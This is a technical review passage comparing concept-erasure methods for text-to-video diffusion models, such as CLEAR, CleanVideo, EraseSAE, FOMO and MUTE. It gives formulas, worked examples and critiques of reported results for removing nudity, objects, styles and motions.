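When Li and colleagues used a single adapter for all 16 concepts, the Fréchet Video Distance rose to 729, which they take as evidence for separate adapters. But that version also had no router, so the adapter acted on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to any target concept. The missing router could account for much of the increase.

Liao and colleagues had better results with a shared module in CleanVideo. When they erased five objects from CogVideoX-2B at once, the average detection rate for those objects fell from 81.5 to 4.0 per cent, while recognition of other objects fell only from 79.7 to 76.8 per cent. The module adjusts its strength according to the prompt, the picture and the denoising step, so it can stay nearly inactive on unrelated prompts. Five objects are an easier test than 16 mixed concepts, but the result shows that a shared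 module need not ruin the model. CleanVideo appeared a month before FADE, which Li and colleagues describe as the first framework, to their knowledge, to erase multiple concepts from one text-to-video model.

The two studies disagree sharply about VideoEraser on CogVideoX-2B, even for the same objects.

| Object left by VideoEraser | Liao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 66.2% | 21.7% |
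| Church | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| French horn | 69.1% | 20.3% |

How each team adapted VideoEraser to several concepts probably matters more than the difference in scoring. Xu and colleagues represent a target with a single averaged vector. Averaging five unrelated object names would give a vector that doesn't represent any of them well. Checking each name separately would avoid this, but neither team says which approach it used. FADE's lead over VideoEraser on many concepts may therefore depend on how well Li and colleagues adapted the older method.

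### Cost and suitability

FADE's closed-form edit takes about a minute for any of the concept sets Li and colleagues timed, and training each adapter takes about four hours on one L20 graphics card. Sixteen adapters therefore take about 64 GPU-hours, although a developer can train them in parallel. They need 18.4 megabytes of storage. Two active adapters slow generation by 4.5 per cent.

Adding a seventeenth concept later is harder because the joint edit would change and the existing adapters would not have been trained on the new concept's prompts. Li and colleagues leave this to future work. EraseAnything++ combines the adapters for several concepts in a weighted sum, but Fan and colleagues demonstrate this only on images.

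FADE suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and has a long list of concepts to remove. It needs the original key and value matrices during generation, because the strength of the edit changes from step to step, and its adapters depend on a router. Anyone who downloaded the whole system could restore the original matrices and switch the adapters off. EraseAnything++ suits a public release better because a developer can merge its low-rank adapters into the weights and publish only the result.

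## Limiting the edit to the right layers, regions and denoising steps

Editing every layer, patch and denoising step is likely to remove the target concept, but it also changes the surrounding scenery, people and movement. A narrower edit does less damage but may miss the concept in some frames, or when a user describes it in different words. The developer therefore has to find out which layers, patches and steps involve the concept before suppressing it.

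*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists methods for image models that select individual weights, neurons, transformer blocks, denoising steps or patterns of activation. Among video methods, CLEAR edits a single layer of the text encoder, CleanVideo and EraseSAE adjust the edit by region and denoising step, and FOMO trains the model with a mask that follows the concept from frame to frame.

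### CLEAR: choosing one layer

CLEAR, the method in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, looks for the layer where the target concept is easiest to separate from everything else. It searches the 24 blocks of the T5 text encoder, not the denoising network. The edit therefore changes the vectors that encode the prompt, and every frame and denoising step receives the same altered vectors.

The search uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features out of 131,072. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) had already applied this kind of network to the text encoder of an image model. CLEAR weights each feature $i$ by its activation $f_i^{\mathrm{neg}}$ on the prompts without the concept:

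$$m_i^{\mathrm{shared}} = \frac{f_i^{\mathrm{neg}}}{\max_k f_k^{\mathrm{neg}}}, \qquad m_i^{\mathrm{spec}} = 1 - m_i^{\mathrm{shared}}$$

Summing the activations with each set of weights gives a shared total $S_{\mathrm{uni}}$ and a concept-specific total $S_{\mathrm{spe}}$. A layer's separation score is $\log(1 + S_{\mathrm{uni}}/S_{\mathrm{spe}})$, and lower is better.

Suppose three features respond to the parachute, the desert and the performer, respectively, and their activations on the parachute prompt are (3, 2, 1) at each of two layers.

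| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without the parachute | (0, 2, 1) | (1.5, 2, 1) |
| Concept-specific weights | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0.5) |
| Concept-specific total | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Shared total | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Score | 0.54 | 1.57 |

Layer A is the better choice because its parachute feature stays inactive when there is no parachute. CLEAR alternates between training the autoencoder and training a preference for each layer until one layer dominates, which takes about two hours on an H100 graphics card. During generation, it subtracts the concept-specific part of each vector, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$ of 10.

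The example also shows a flaw in the weights. The performer feature is equally active with and without the parachute, but it still gets a weight of 0.5, because the formula compares it with the strongest feature instead of comparing its activation between the two prompts. At $\gamma = 10$ the edit subtracts 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 from its activation of 1, leaving −4. This may be one reason why clips fit their prompts less well after CLEAR. For nudity prompts on Wan2.2-5B, the similarity between clip and prompt fell from 0.231 to 0.175, compared with 0.217 for T2VUnlearning. Some fall is unavoidable, since the prompts describe the erased concept.

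The main results are shares of frames that still contain the concept, in per cent.

| Test | Unedited | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, Wan2.2-5B | 61.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 | 12.8 |
| Ten objects, CogVideoX-2B | 56.2 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 48.7 | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 35.2 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell, Wan2.2-5B | 69.6 | – | – | 25.6 |
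| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | 31.8 | – | – | 22.2 |

CLEAR is clearly ahead on Wan2.2-5B. On CogVideoX-2B, it only ties with T2VUnlearning on objects, although its imaging quality is higher (0.47 against 0.39). CLEAR does poorly in the last row, removing less than a third of the nudity that the attack prompts produce on CogVideoX-2B, while Ye and colleagues reported that T2VUnlearning removed about three-quarters on the same backbone and prompt set. For styles, CLEAR has the best balance of erasure and preservation for all five painters on Wan2.2-5B, but T2VUnlearning beats it for four of the five on CogVideoX-2B.

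### Does the erasure curve have a V shape?

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* plots the share of frames with the concept against the depth of the edited block. It describes the curves as V-shaped, with edits at middle depths leaving less of the concept than shallower or deeper ones. The parachute results fit this description. A manual search found that block 8 was best, leaving the parachute in 15.8 per cent of frames. CLEAR chose block 6, which left it in 18.4 per cent. When the search scored blocks only by how well the autoencoder reproduced the vectors, and not by separation, it chose block 13, which left the parachute in 27.0 per cent.

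For the English springer, the manual search found block 12 best, with no springers left, but CLEAR's choice of block 2 left only 4.8 per cent. Two good blocks so far apart don't suggest a single minimum. The results for nudity on Wan2.2-5B fit the V shape worst. In the table, prompt match is the similarity score multiplied by 100, and the unedited model scores 23.1.

| Edited block | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
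|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with nudity, % | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 32.9 | 13.4 | 28.0 |
| Match with the prompt | 8.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

CLEAR edits block 18, where the edit erases the least nudity but preserves the prompt best. When the edit is made at block 16 or earlier, the clips hardly match their prompts, so the low nudity there may only mean that the edit has destroyed the prompt's content. A linear classifier that distinguishes nude prompts from others has an error rate of over 4 per cent in the first nine blocks and about 0.5 per cent from block 18 on. In this test, better separation therefore coincides with better prompt preservation rather than with stronger erasure.

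The 32.9 per cent at block 18 also conflicts with the 11.1 per cent in the main results for the same block and backbone. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is typical, CLEAR does worse than T2VUnlearning on this task.

The strength of the edit, $\gamma$, matters as much as the layer. Raising $\gamma$ from 8 to 12 lowered nudity from 28.4 to 3.2 per cent but halved the match with the prompt. Editing the two best layers together left nudity in 30.1 per cent of frames, so adding layers does not replace tuning. A developer using CLEAR should try several blocks and strengths around its choice and check both nudity and prompt match for each.

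### CleanVideo: three gates on one edit

CleanVideo works inside the denoising network, where the edit can differ between patches. Liao and colleagues assume that a concept occupies only a few directions in the network's hidden states. For a hidden state $h$, they change only the coordinates along $K$ fixed directions, the rows of a matrix $R$:

$$h' = h + R^\top\big(g \odot (Ah + b - Rh)\big)$$

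Here $Rh$ gives the current coordinates, and $Ah + b$ gives the coordinates a harmless substitute should have. CleanVideo learns $A$ and $b$ by making the edited model's prediction for "a nude woman swimming" match the original model's prediction for "a woman in a swimsuit swimming". The gate $g$ sets how far each coordinate moves toward the substitute's, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way).

The gate is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The visual gate depends on the patch's hidden state and the prompt, the time gate on the denoising step, and the text gate on the prompt alone. Suppose a coordinate is 5 and its target is 1. For a patch showing a naked body late in denoising, with visual, time and text gates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and the new value is 5 + 0.684 × (1 − 5) = 2.26. The table changes one gate at a time from this example.

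| Case | Visual | Time | Text | Product | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, late step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 2.26 |
| Body, early step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 4.32 |
| Sky, late step | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 4.85 |
| Harmless prompt, late step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 4.86 |

A single closed gate blocks the edit. During training, CleanVideo also penalises gates that open on any of 300 harmless prompts, such as a swimmer diving into a pool.

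The time gate varies with the denoising step, not with a frame's position in the clip, so only the visual gate can respond to a concept that appears in a few frames. By contrast, FADE's control, as Li and colleagues built it, varies with the frame's position but can't respond to what the frame shows.

Liao and colleagues plot the gates over 50 denoising steps for nudity prompts. The text gate rises early and levels off around step 15, the visual gate climbs gradually, and the time gate opens sharply near the end. The text gate's curve contradicts their formula, in which the gate's only input is a summary of the prompt, which doesn't change during generation. Either the code gives that gate another input or the plot shows something else.

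### CleanVideo's results and its need for a substitute

On prompts from SafeSora, CleanVideo reduced the share of clips with any detected nudity from 20.3 to 1.7 per cent on CogVideoX-2B, from 20.4 to 2.6 per cent on CogVideoX-5B and from 26.8 to 7.5 per cent on HunyuanVideo. The next-best method on each model left 7.5, 3.6 and 14.4 per cent, respectively. CleanVideo also had the lowest share of clips with an erased object or style detected in any frame.

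The 1.7 per cent figure is probably a little optimistic, because Liao and colleagues tried one to nine directions on the same SafeSora test and used four, which gave the lowest rate. With four to nine directions, the average is 2.7 per cent, still well below 7.5. The clips were also short, at 17 frames. When an attacker optimised prompts against the protected model, 22 of 100 clips were unsafe, compared with 47 for the unedited model.

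Liao and colleagues tested the gates by fixing each one in turn at 0.5. The figures are the percentage of clips in which nudity remained and, for the other two concepts, the percentage of frames in which the concept remained.

| Concept and backbone | All gates | No visual gate | No time gate | No text gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, HunyuanVideo | 7.5 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Chain saw, CogVideoX-2B | 6.8 | 20.8 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
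| Van Gogh's style, CogVideoX-2B | 25.5 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 36.5 |

Holding a gate at one half also weakens the edit. The cap is the same in all three versions, so comparing them with one another is more informative than comparing them with the full method. The visual gate matters most for the chain saw, which occupies one part of the picture. For the painter's style, which covers the whole picture, the text gate matters about as much as the visual one, and losing the text gate also did the most harm to other styles. The time gate mainly preserves the rest of the clip. Without it, subject consistency in the nudity test fell from 96.9 to 88.6.

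CleanVideo depends on a good substitute prompt. Deleting the chainsaw from the prompt ("a man in the forest") left it visible in 6.8 per cent of frames. The figure was 19.1 per cent when an axe replaced it and 28.3 per cent when the prompt said "without chainsaw", perhaps because the text encoder still processes the word. Liao and colleagues limit their claims to concepts for which they can reliably specify a substitute or a deletion. Visible blood is one such concept, and the share of clips showing it fell from 84 to 14 per cent. Gore fell only from 91 to 35 per cent, in a test of 12 prompts that excluded violent actions. They make no claim about violence in general, which has no obvious harmless counterpart.

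### EraseSAE: sparse features as a mask

*EraseSAE* trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the video network. *SAeUron* had earlier used such autoencoders to erase concepts from image models. EraseSAE's autoencoder applies convolutions to each frame, so that neighbouring patches are processed together, and splits its features into two groups. One group learns to reproduce the surrounding scene, and the other learns to reproduce the target concepts, with a set of features reserved for each concept. EraseSAE uses the video network's attention to the concept's words to mark the regions for this training.

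To find the features that belong to a concept, EraseSAE compares a feature's average activation on that concept, $\mu_c$, with its highest average on anything else, $\mu_{\mathrm{base}}$, whether background or another target:

$$S = \mu_c \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\mu_c}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}}\right)$$

Suppose the target is Barack Obama. A feature that averages 0.8 on his clips and at most 0.4 elsewhere scores 0.8 × log 2 = 0.55. A feature that responds to any face, with 0.9 on Obama and 0.85 on Elon Musk, scores only 0.05. EraseSAE also discards features that fire in too few of the concept's examples.

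Subtracting the chosen features hardly worked. On HunyuanVideo, nudity remained in 51.3 per cent of frames, compared with 68.1 per cent for the unedited model. One possible cause, which *SAEmnesia* addresses in image models, is that a concept is often split across many features, so removing some leaves the rest. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests the wider assumption that a feature which identifies a concept is also a good place to control it.

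EraseSAE instead uses the features to draw a mask $M_t$ at each denoising step within a chosen interval, and steers towards a safe prompt only inside it:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, p) - s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t, p_{\mathrm{safe}})] \odot M_t$$

If the network predicts 0.30 for the original prompt and 0.12 for the safe one, a strength of $s = 1$ gives 0.12 inside the mask and leaves 0.30 outside. The table compares this with the alternatives on HunyuanVideo. Structural similarity is a score out of 100 for how closely a clip matches the unedited model's clip.

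| Intervention | Frames with nudity | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the concept's features | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations in the mask to zero | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Steer towards a safe prompt in the mask | 7.1% | 65.7 |

The sparse features determine where the safe prompt erases the concept. Their precision matters, since a conventional autoencoder without convolutions left 12.8 per cent nudity and lowered the similarity to 57.0. *EraseSAE* doesn't test the same steering with a mask taken directly from attention, which would show whether the autoencoder is worth training.

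EraseSAE improves on T2VUnlearning mainly by preserving more of the content that isn't being erased. On CogVideoX-5B, nudity remained in 2.62 per cent of frames with EraseSAE and 2.88 per cent with T2VUnlearning. With 100 test prompts and one 32-frame clip per prompt, that difference would be about eight frames, which could all come from one clip. The preservation gap was much larger. Structural similarity was 75 with EraseSAE and 42 with T2VUnlearning, and the scores for ordinary objects were 78 and 52 respectively. In tests on five celebrities, a detector still recognised the erased person 8.0 per cent of the time on CogVideoX-5B and 19.2 per cent on HunyuanVideo.

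The mask can follow a concept from frame to frame, but *EraseSAE* reports only averages over frames, so the mask's effect on brief leaks is unknown. The extra prediction for the safe prompt nearly doubles generation time on HunyuanVideo, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds per frame. A developer may be able to skip the training for nudity and celebrities, because Hugging Face's *EraseSAE Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoints* page offers the trained autoencoders.

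### FOMO: a loss for everything else in the scene

FOMO trains low-rank adapters on HunyuanVideo using only a pair of prompts, one with the concept and one with a substitute. Rudnik and colleagues build its mask separately for each frame. They find the patch that responds most strongly to the concept's words, then score every other patch by how similar its attention output is to that patch's. For a flamingo, plain attention picks out a few distinctive spots, while the similarity mask covers more of the bird. They rescale the scores from 0 to 1 within each frame, so every frame has a fully masked patch, even if the concept is absent. This prevents the mask from missing a brief appearance of the concept, but it may also alter frames without it.

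With $H$ for the original model's attention output and $H_{\mathrm{safe}}$ for its output under the substitute prompt, the training target is

$$H^* = H + \alpha M \odot (H_{\mathrm{safe}} - H)$$

Rudnik and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for nudity. A patch with a mask value of 0.9 therefore overshoots the substitute, moving 4.5 times the distance to it. Even a patch with a value of 0.2 moves the whole way, so the edit spreads further than the mask's soft edges suggest.

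A second loss protects the scene by penalising changes in the attention values $V$ outside the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \lVert (1 - M) \odot (V_{\mathrm{new}} - V_{\mathrm{old}}) \rVert^2$$

They apply it only at the first and noisiest of 30 denoising steps, when the overall layout forms. The table shows what each loss contributes on detailed nudity prompts. Similarity compares each frame's features with those of the matching frame in the unedited clip, and 1 means no change.

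| Version | Unsafe clips | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited HunyuanVideo | 80% | – |
| T2VUnlearning | 30% | 0.41 |
| Erasure loss alone | 4% | 0.54 |
| Erasure loss, whole scene protected | 44% | 0.69 |
| Erasure loss, scene protected outside the mask (FOMO) | 26% | 0.68 |

The mask is useful because protecting the whole scene gives the same similarity but far more unsafe clips. However, protection raises the share of unsafe clips from 4 to 26 per cent. The erasure loss alone outperforms T2VUnlearning on both measures, so a developer who can't accept nudity should start with that loss and add protection gradually. Failed erasure also raises the similarity score, because a clip that still shows the nudity looks more like the original. Measuring similarity only on clips where erasure succeeded would be fairer.

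FOMO reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 53.1 to 19.5 per cent across four sets of nudity prompts. It did better on several other kinds of unsafe content, using a separate adapter for each.

| Content | Unedited | SAFREE | FOMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 59.0% | 47.6% | 7.8% |
| Animal abuse | 59.3% | 37.0% | 7.4% |
| Terrorism | 52.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| Racism | 57.8% | 42.2% | 28.9% |
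| Gore | 67.2% | 60.7% | 14.8% |

For public figures, average similarity to the erased face fell from 0.58 to 0.08, while similarity to the other four faces was 0.50. For objects, the share of frames in which the classifier's top prediction was the erased object fell from 71.1 to 7.6 per cent, and the classifier still recognised the other objects in 66.6 per cent. Rudnik and colleagues also apply FOMO to motions.

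Their object comparison with SAFREE is unreliable. The recognition rates for the ten objects add up to the same total whichever object SAFREE was supposed to erase, and erased and preserved objects both average 35.97 per cent. They apparently scored the same set of clips ten times.

As with CleanVideo, the choice of substitute affects the result. Close substitutes, such as a trumpet for a French horn, preserved other objects better than distant ones (69.4 against 66.6 per cent) but left the erased object among the classifier's first five guesses more than twice as often. Some of that difference arises because the classifier also lists objects that resemble the substitute. When a hot-air balloon replaced the parachute, "parachute" was the first guess in 1.5 per cent of frames but among the first five in 95 per cent.

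Rudnik and colleagues acknowledge that FOMO can't isolate a concept that consists of the whole situation. In one example, a crowd and police officers surround a body in the street. After erasure, the body is gone and the people no longer look at the place where it lay. Elsewhere, people who were fleeing an explosion now run along laughing, and a masked burglar enters a house where a woman greets him. Rudnik and colleagues argue that such changes are necessary because a crowd staring at an empty pavement would make no sense. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that the unedited clip is no longer a standard for what to preserve, and similarity to it is a poor measure of the new scene's quality.

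### Matching the method to the concept

None of the four papers tests any of the other three papers' methods, so the choice of method depends mostly on what the developer already knows about the concept.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Where the edit can vary during generation |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | many prompt pairs with and without the concept | nowhere; all frames get the same altered prompt |
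| CleanVideo | 500 target prompts with substitutes, 300 harmless prompts | patches, frames and denoising steps |
| EraseSAE | hundreds of prompts per concept, a safe version of the user's prompt | patches, frames and denoising steps |
| FOMO | one prompt pair and the words that name the concept | nowhere; the mask acts only in training |

A mask helps most with something that has an outline, such as a face, an exposed body or a chain saw. EraseSAE suits cases where the background must stay nearly identical, provided the system can write a safe version of each incoming prompt. CleanVideo doesn't need a safe version of the prompt during generation, and it has the best clip-level evidence on nudity. A painter's style has no outline, so a mask would have to cover the whole frame. CleanVideo handles style through its text gate. When prompts combined a painter's style with an object, the share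 of clips showing the style fell from 94 to 10 per cent, while the object was recognised almost as often as before.

Of the four methods, only FOMO has results for violence or animal abuse, and a developer who uses it has to accept a different scene. FOMO is also the only one suited to publishing the model, because it trains low-rank adapters that can be merged into the model's weights. CLEAR, CleanVideo and EraseSAE each rely on a separate component during generation, which users of a published model could remove.

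## Erasing a motion instead of an object

Kicking, stabbing and dancing are motion concepts, defined by how something moves, regardless of who or what is moving. A developer who erases kicking wants to keep the person, the room and every other movement in the clip.

A single frame often can't show whether a motion is present. Suppose a clip shows a man drawing a knife, and a detector for "drawing a knife" gives its five frames the scores 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Played backwards, the clip shows him putting the knife away, but the frames are the same, so the detector gives the same scores in reverse order. Both versions average 0.54 and peak at 1. A frame-average rate, an any-frame rate or a peak-frame score therefore can't distinguish the two actions, however accurate the detector is.

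A motion is also harder than an object to identify from a prompt's wording. De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Motion Unlearning* that a model may generate a punch from "a man pulls his arm back and then swings it forward", which names no violent act. They also note that the same movement can be appropriate in martial arts training and harmful elsewhere.

### Where a motion can be removed

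*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* first disturbs two parts of Wan2.1 to see which one would allow a single motion to be removed. It measures the effect with a motion consistency score, which comes from X-CLIP, a model that compares a whole clip with a text. A higher score means the target motion is more clearly present.

The first experiment set the verb's text vectors to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers, for prompts like "A person kicks another person". The score fell by an average of 0.70 across six motions. It fell by 1.53 for pushing but rose by 0.10 for punching, so the verb contributes much to some motions and little to others.

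They then changed how the network encodes time. Wan2.1 encodes which frame a video token belongs to by rotating the token's query and key through an angle that grows with the frame's position. Shrinking these angles to zero gives every frame the same position in time. The clips became almost still, losing camera movement and background motion as well as the target motion, so changing the time encoding is a poor way to erase a single motion.

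### How MUTE works

The method they built, MUTE, changes the network's prediction during generation and leaves the weights alone. At each denoising step it does the following:

1. Replace the text vectors of the target word, such as "kicks", with the average vector of the whole prompt sequence. Call the original prompt $p$ and the altered one $\tilde{p}$.
2. Predict the velocity with both, and take the difference $d = v(z_t, p) - v(z_t, \tilde{p})$. This estimates what the word contributes.
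3. Measure the size of $d$ at each patch of each frame, and divide by the largest value in the clip. This gives a gate $M$ between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract $\alpha M \odot d$ from the prompted prediction, with $\alpha = 5$, and only then apply guidance.

With guidance scale $w$, the result equals the ordinary guided prediction minus $w\alpha M \odot d$. The table compares MUTE with using the altered prompt alone. It continues the earlier example, in which ordinary guidance at $w = 5$ gives 0.70.

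| Patch | Word's contribution $d$ | Gate | Altered prompt only | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking leg | 0.03 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Torso | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Background | 0.0015 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.698 |

MUTE goes further than the altered prompt where the gate is above 0.2 and less far elsewhere. The gate depends on the largest value in the clip, so one frame with a very strong kick weakens the correction in all the others. A fainter kick could therefore survive at another moment, but the published score covers whole clips and would not show when this happens.

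MUTE needs three predictions per step instead of two, which makes generation about 47 per cent slower. It can erase a motion and an object together, such as a kick and the door it lands on, but this requires a fourth prediction. MUTE does nothing if the prompt doesn't contain the target word, so a user who describes a punch as an arm swinging forward gets the unedited model's output.

### MUTE's results

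The main test covers 20 mostly violent motions on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, with up to three prompts for each.

| Method | Average fall in motion score | Motions weakened, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.09 | 13 |
| Negative prompting | 0.24 | 14 |
| ESD | 0.33 | 11 |
| T2VUnlearning | 0.50 | 15 |
| VideoEraser | 1.09 | 19 |
| MUTE | 1.24 | 19 |

MUTE and VideoEraser are clearly ahead of the rest, but this score doesn't establish which of the two is better. MUTE does better on 14 motions and VideoEraser on six, including choking, where MUTE's score rose by 0.40 and VideoEraser's fell by 2.52. Their average difference of 0.15 is smaller than its standard error across the 20 motions, about 0.20.

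Results for individual motions are even less certain. MUTE's score for punching rose by 0.08 in a preliminary comparison on six motions but fell by 3.81 in the main test, the largest fall in the table.

An ablation on five motions raises a doubt about the LPIPS score, which measures how different each frame looks from the matching frame of the unedited clip, with 0 meaning identical.

| Version | Fall in motion score | LPIPS |
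|---|---|---|
| MUTE | 1.84 | 0.697 |
| Without the gate | 1.97 | 0.694 |
| Altered prompt only | 1.53 | 0.647 |
| Random direction of the same size | 1.19 | 0.503 |

Pushing the prediction in a random direction produces almost two-thirds of MUTE's effect, so much of that effect may come simply from disturbing the clip. Averaging out one word produces 83 per cent of the effect without a gate or an extra subtraction. The gate makes no measurable difference to either score. The researchers say it prevents background artefacts, which they judged by eye.

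Preservation is also hard to judge from the numbers. In the published examples, a man who kicked a door now stands calmly in front of it, and a person who stomped on a cardboard box bends over it instead. But across the 20 motions, the average LPIPS is 0.69 and the average structural similarity is 0.31, where 1 means identical. Both scores get worse when a leg moves as well as when a wall changes, so some loss is unavoidable. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* reports these scores only for MUTE, so there is no way to tell whether VideoEraser changes the scene more or less.

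On CogVideoX-2B, the average motion score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and it rose for six of the 20 motions, including shooting, which went from 2.03 to 3.00. The unedited model scored below zero on kicking, tripping and dragging, so it may not have generated those motions properly. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to joint attention, where changing a text vector affects the prediction more diffusely. They tested no other method on this backbone.

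### FOMO's motion-sensitive heads

Rudnik and colleagues adapted FOMO to motion by changing how it locates the concept. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each produce their own output for every patch. A mask for "running" averaged over all the heads covers much of the runner and some of the surroundings. Rudnik and colleagues therefore keep only the heads whose output changes most from frame to frame.

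They rank the heads with the Calinski–Harabasz index, a measure of how well data fall into clusters, and treat each frame as a cluster:

$$\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{B/(F-1)}{W/(P-F)}$$

Here $B$ is the spread of the frame averages around the overall average, weighted by the number of patches in a frame, and $W$ is the spread of the patches around their own frame's average. There are $F$ frames and $P$ patches in total. The table shows three invented heads, each with two frames of two patches.

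| Head | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | $B$ | $W$ | CHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 1, 9 | 2, 10 | 1 | 64 | 0.03 |
| C | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

FOMO would choose head A, whose output changes over time, and reject head B, whose output mostly reflects the layout of the picture. The index is zero for head C even though something has moved from one patch to the other, because the frame averages are the same. The index also does not distinguish what is moving, so a camera pan or a change of light could raise it as much as a running person does.

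In each of 13 blocks of HunyuanVideo, FOMO selects the five heads with the highest index, about a fifth of the total. It builds the mask from those heads and applies the erasure loss only to their outputs. The masked preservation loss works as it does for objects. The edit is less confined than the training target, because the low-rank adapters apply to the whole query and key matrices for text and can change the other heads too.

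Rudnik and colleagues show pictures in which the selected heads give a tighter mask around a runner, but their numerical ablation covers only nudity and the two losses. Nobody has published the result of erasing a motion with all the heads, so the benefit of using only five heads is unmeasured. Rudnik and colleagues also did not test any other method on motion.

FOMO replaces each motion with a named alternative, as it does with objects. A video-language model, Qwen3-VL, then judged whether the clip still showed the original action. The last column gives VBench's dynamic degree as a fraction.

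| Motion and replacement | Clips with the motion, before → after | Dynamic degree, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Running → walking | 100% → 20% | 0.90 → 0.70 |
| Jumping → standing still | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.10 |
| Dancing → standing still | 100% → 10% | 0.75 → 0.30 |
| Fighting → talking calmly | 95% → 0% | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Brandishing a knife → holding it down | 100% → 45% | 0.85 → 0.55 |
| Sticking out the tongue → mouth closed | 100% → 0% | 0.15 → 0.20 |

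The average rate falls from 96.7 to 12.5 per cent. All the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests 20 clips for each motion. With so few clips, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent even if the measured rate were zero. Erasure works least well for the knife, perhaps because the replacement still includes a person holding one. LPIPS averages 0.35, about half of MUTE's value, but the backbones, prompts and motions all differ.

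### What carries over from skeletons

Earlier work on erasing motion used models that generate a moving 3D skeleton from text. De Matteis and colleagues used keywords to sort two datasets of recorded movement into violent and safe motions. Violent motions make up 7.7 per cent of HumanML3D and 14.9 per cent of Motion-X.

*Human Motion Unlearning* introduces Latent Code Replacement, a method for models that store movement as a sequence of codes from a fixed list. For each code, the method divides the number of violent motions that use it by the number of safe ones. A code in 60 violent and 20 safe motions scores 3, while one in 500 violent and 10,000 safe motions scores 0.05. The method then overwrites the highest-scoring codes with a randomly chosen safe code plus a little noise. The 2025 version of the paper reports that inserting a single code into harmless sequences produced a high left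 kick, and inserting a different one produced a lower right kick.

They also retrained each model from scratch without the violent motions, to see how a model behaves when it has never learned them. The table gives the Fréchet distance between generated and real motions for one model, MoMask, on HumanML3D. RECE extends UCE by repeating the edit for similar phrasings.

| Version | Distance from real violent motions | Distance from real safe motions |
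|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.16 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without violence | 16.36 | 0.075 |
| ESD | 15.04 | 30.679 |
| UCE | 11.86 | 0.090 |
| RECE | 6.95 | 0.144 |
| Latent Code Replacement | 15.66 | 0.050 |

Code replacement comes closest to the retrained model on violent prompts and keeps safe motion almost intact. ESD ruined the model, even though its result in the middle column is nearly as good. On Motion-X, code replacement had almost no effect, raising the distance from violent motions from 6.89 to 7.08, compared with 9.94 for the retrained model.

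In *SafeMo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that harmless motions use the same codes, so replacing those codes can disturb everyday movement. They use a diffusion model without a code list. They train a low-rank adapter to make the model better at violent motion and worse at safe motion, then subtract it from the original weights.

Code replacement can't transfer directly to Wan, CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo, because their compressors produce continuous values instead of codes from a list. Subtracting an adapter could in principle work in any of these networks, but SafeMo's training losses use joint positions and foot contact, which a video model doesn't output. A skeleton has no face, clothes or background, so these studies can't show whether an edit preserves a scene. Retraining a reference model took De Matteis and colleagues about a day per dataset on one graphics card, but a large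 video model would need far more computation.

Their point about indirect wording does carry over, because MUTE misses a punch that the prompt doesn't name.

### How far the scores agree with people

The only published comparison between an automatic motion score and human judgement in this work is small. Seventeen volunteers watched 20 unedited Wan2.1 clips, each alongside the versions from MUTE and VideoEraser, without knowing which method had produced which. They judged MUTE better at suppressing the action in 57.9 per cent of 340 judgements and VideoEraser better in 12.1 per cent, and called the rest similar. They preferred MUTE's visual quality in 82.4 per cent of judgements and VideoEraser's in 7.6 per cent.

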